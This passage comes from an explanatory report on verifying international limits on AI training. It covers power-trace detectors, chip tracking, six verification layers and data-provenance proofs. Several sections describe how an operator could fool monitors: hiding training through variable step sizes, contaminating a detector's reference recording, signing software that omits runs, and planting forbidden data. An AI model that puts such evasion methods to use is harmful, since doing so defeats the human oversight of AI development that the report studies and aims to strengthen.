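The power consumption of a large training run also rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that uses a single meter for a whole data centre to follow this cycle, even when its speed drifts.

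The method was tested on simulated data for a data centre that claims to be serving customers. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide the training, the only one that worked was varying the amount of work per training step enormously. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, hiding also meant that a model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss.

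The meter detects a regular cycle, which other programs can also have. Ansari similarly notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish climate simulations and financial modelling from AI training. The method would also be of little use while the example cluster is openly training a model, because the declared run would set it off. Nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre.

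A sensor on each chip gives more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so that anything unusual would trigger it. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with serving customers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way its examples didn't include. The result is encouraging, but Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights and didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

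### Finding hidden clusters

None of these methods can check training on a cluster the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a developer can spread a training run over several sites. Inspectors would count existing chips, install cameras, and track new chips from the factory.

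Chip smuggling could make undeclared training hard to detect. Gomes reports that American prosecutors dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips. If they were all in one place and ran at 50% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in 44 days.

### Six layers of verification

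Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four parts of the task:

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of every job | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared job | Nobody has worked out how to do the full comparison |
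| Analog sensors | Power and other measurements show how much the chips did, while trusted chips repeat parts of the declared jobs | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

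The last three layers need little new technology. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and many of the people involved in a run of that size would notice if its declaration were false. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who has reported something. An employee may also know a fact that contradicts the declaration without realising there has been a violation, so employees could check the parts that concern their own work. These layers will weaken if AI systems take over much of the work and fewer people are involved.

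The technical layers are much less mature. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and expect states to be able to get around these layers until there is substantial progress. They list suitable taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and jointly secured clusters among those that still need developing. Even a working tap could keep only a sample of the data, because at 100 gigabytes per second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The two Kimpson papers have since made some progress on sensors.

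### The mechanisms compared by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and Thiergart consider three goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs on known chips, and confirming the results of model tests. For each, they compare methods that need physical access with methods that need new technology. They wrote the comparison for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

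Inspectors could start locating chips immediately if states let them in. Chips could also report their own location, which a verifier would confirm by measuring how quickly they reply to servers around the world. This reveals less about the data centre than an inspection does, but anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart are particularly interested in limiting communication to rule out large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. With an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, the group could still send out about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but sending one full set of updates for the example model would take more than nine days, as calculated earlier for a phone. Such a limit probably needs only minor changes to existing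 hardware, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it must be strict enough to stop developers from training with methods that communicate less often, such as federated averaging.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about power measurements, which they think a state could probably fool, although temporary access to the code would help. Later tests by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that fooling a meter may take considerable resources. Scher and Thiergart call the jointly trusted data centre needed for re-execution "a tall order". They expect engineers could design and test one version of the separate guarantee processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. For confirming test results, they favour trusted execution environments, but warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

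Overall, they describe the vast majority of the approaches as "not ready to be implemented, requiring years of R&D first". Both reports therefore broadly conclude that states could begin soon with inspections, interviews and whistleblowers, but that the methods that reveal less and depend less on people will take years.

### Who controls the verification system

Baker and colleagues warn that a system that can monitor every large AI cluster could leak secrets, hold back innovation, and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. A network tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable but would be easy to abuse.

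The risk is greatest when a verification tool can also stop a computer. Some proposals would make AI chips slow down unless they regularly receive a licence. This would make hidden clusters useless, but a state that controlled the licences could shut down a rival's hospitals or research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Alternatively, a small set of the developer's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitors their communication. The verifier would see which chips are running but could not turn them off.

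### False data and false measurements

A proof or attestation can be correct even when its inputs are false. To check training data, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of documents to their sources. The developer could point to a document's position in a public dataset, ask a supplier to confirm that it provided the document, or supply the program that generated it.

A determined developer can interfere with each of these sources. It could publish a web page containing disguised forbidden material and wait for a public dataset to include it. To guard against this, the verifier could accept only older datasets, but models trained on them would contain less information about recent events. The developer could also bribe a supplier or write a program that generates the forbidden material. Tracing the data therefore slows cheating and forces the developer to involve more people,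 but it doesn't prove that the data are harmless.

Measurements have the same weakness. Kimpson's detector learns what is normal from a recording of permitted work, which the operator's chips produce. The verifier sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of the samples in one part of the recording would exceed it. Kimpson added 18 training samples to 340 samples of permitted work, so training made up just over 5% of the total. The threshold rose to the level of the training samples, and the detector then missed all the hidden training in one of the test runs. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. Running some training openly as a test didn't expose the problem either, because the detector still recognised more than 99% of that training.

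### Signed data sources with a proof of training

A data owner can help by publishing a commitment to its records before training starts, as the bank does in Sharma's protocol. The company commits to its training data, proves each training step, and proves whether each record it trained on belongs to the bank's set. An auditor learns how much the two datasets overlap without seeing any records from either.

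Unlike a proof of training alone, this shows whose data the company used. It also lets the bank prove that someone misused its private records without handing them over. Sharma tested the protocol on simple statistical models with up to 23 input values per record. Proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds. Checking a record against the bank's set took 4.5 milliseconds, with a proof size of 20 kilobytes.

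For the example run, those lookups would take 812 days of processing, or about eight days on 100 machines, and produce 312 terabytes of proofs. This is a tiny fraction of what proving the training itself would require. Like any test for exact copies, a lookup misses slightly altered documents.

Sharma's protocol also doesn't yet ensure that its two checks cover the same data. The company commits to its data once by column, for the training proof, and once by row, for the lookups. A dishonest company could put the stolen records in the columns and harmless ones in the rows, and pass both checks.

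Suppliers could also sign the data they deliver, and a proof could show that every training document has a signature from an approved supplier. This would prevent the developer from adding its own documents. But the verifier would still have to trust the suppliers, and the problem of the machine-written biology exercises would remain.

### Audited code inside an enclave

If the developer runs an audited program in an enclave, the auditor can vouch for what the code does and the chip can confirm that this code was loaded. The verifier still has to trust the auditor, the chip and whoever guards the machine.

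This combination also covers only the jobs the developer chooses to run there. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with audited system software that the owner can't remove. This software would write a certificate for every job, and the chip would track the number of certificates with a counter that can only go up. If the counter shows 5,000 and the developer hands over 4,999, the verifier knows that one is missing. The software would still have to recognise model weights and training data that the developer has disguised, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

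An AI agent might eventually do some of the auditor's work inside the enclave. Unlike a person, it could have its memory erased afterwards, so it couldn't take a training recipe to a competitor. Baker and colleagues leave open when such agents will be reliable enough.

### Trusted devices that supply observations to a proof

The sampled-proof design described earlier compares the developer's proofs with a network device's record of the traffic. For re-execution, Baker and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with values that a chip or network tap recorded during the original run.

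The developer then can't invent a history after the fact, but the proof is only as reliable as the device. If someone has tampered with the device, or it misses part of the traffic, the developer can give a mathematically correct proof about a false or incomplete record. The device also can't detect jobs on machines it isn't connected to.

### Inspectors who check the hardware

Inspectors can look for what attestation misses, such as opened servers, swapped chips and hidden power cables. They can also check that backup generators have meters, since a cluster running on unmetered power would make the compute accounts inaccurate. Laboratory technicians could take some chips apart and scan them layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues propose scanning different layers on separate copies at the same time.

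This reduces the need to trust the developer's account of its hardware, and scanning may reveal changes made at the factory. But the developer can still tamper with a machine between visits. Scanning also destroys the chip, so inspectors can't scan the chips that will do the training.

### When two layers fail together

Several layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 10% of violations independently, only 1% get past both. But if half of each layer's misses share a cause, a little over 5% get past both.

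Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but their independence depends on who builds and operates them. A treaty might rely on certificates from AI chips and on network cards that record the traffic between servers. If one company makes both and signs their software, its government could secretly order it to sign new software that omits a training run from both the certificates and the traffic records. The two would still agree, so the verifier would become more confident even though both were false.

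The verifier could avoid this by buying the network devices from a supplier it trusts. It could also repeat a calculation on chips from several makers and compare the results, which would expose a back door unless the makers had coordinated. Two makers in the same country are less independent than they look, because one government could give orders to both.

Even with a power meter from a third company, the verifier would have to record the reference on the suspect chips. The software on those chips could secretly run some training during the recording and so prevent the detector from recognizing training, as in Kimpson's experiment. The verifier could instead record the reference on its own chips of the same type, but those would come from the same manufacturer.

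Whistleblowers and interviews don't depend on the chip maker's keys. They can also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because sabotage involves people who could report it. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, and that several would have to approve it. But a government that can give the manufacturer orders can probably also pressure its employees, so a verifier may have to offer them asylum before they will talk.
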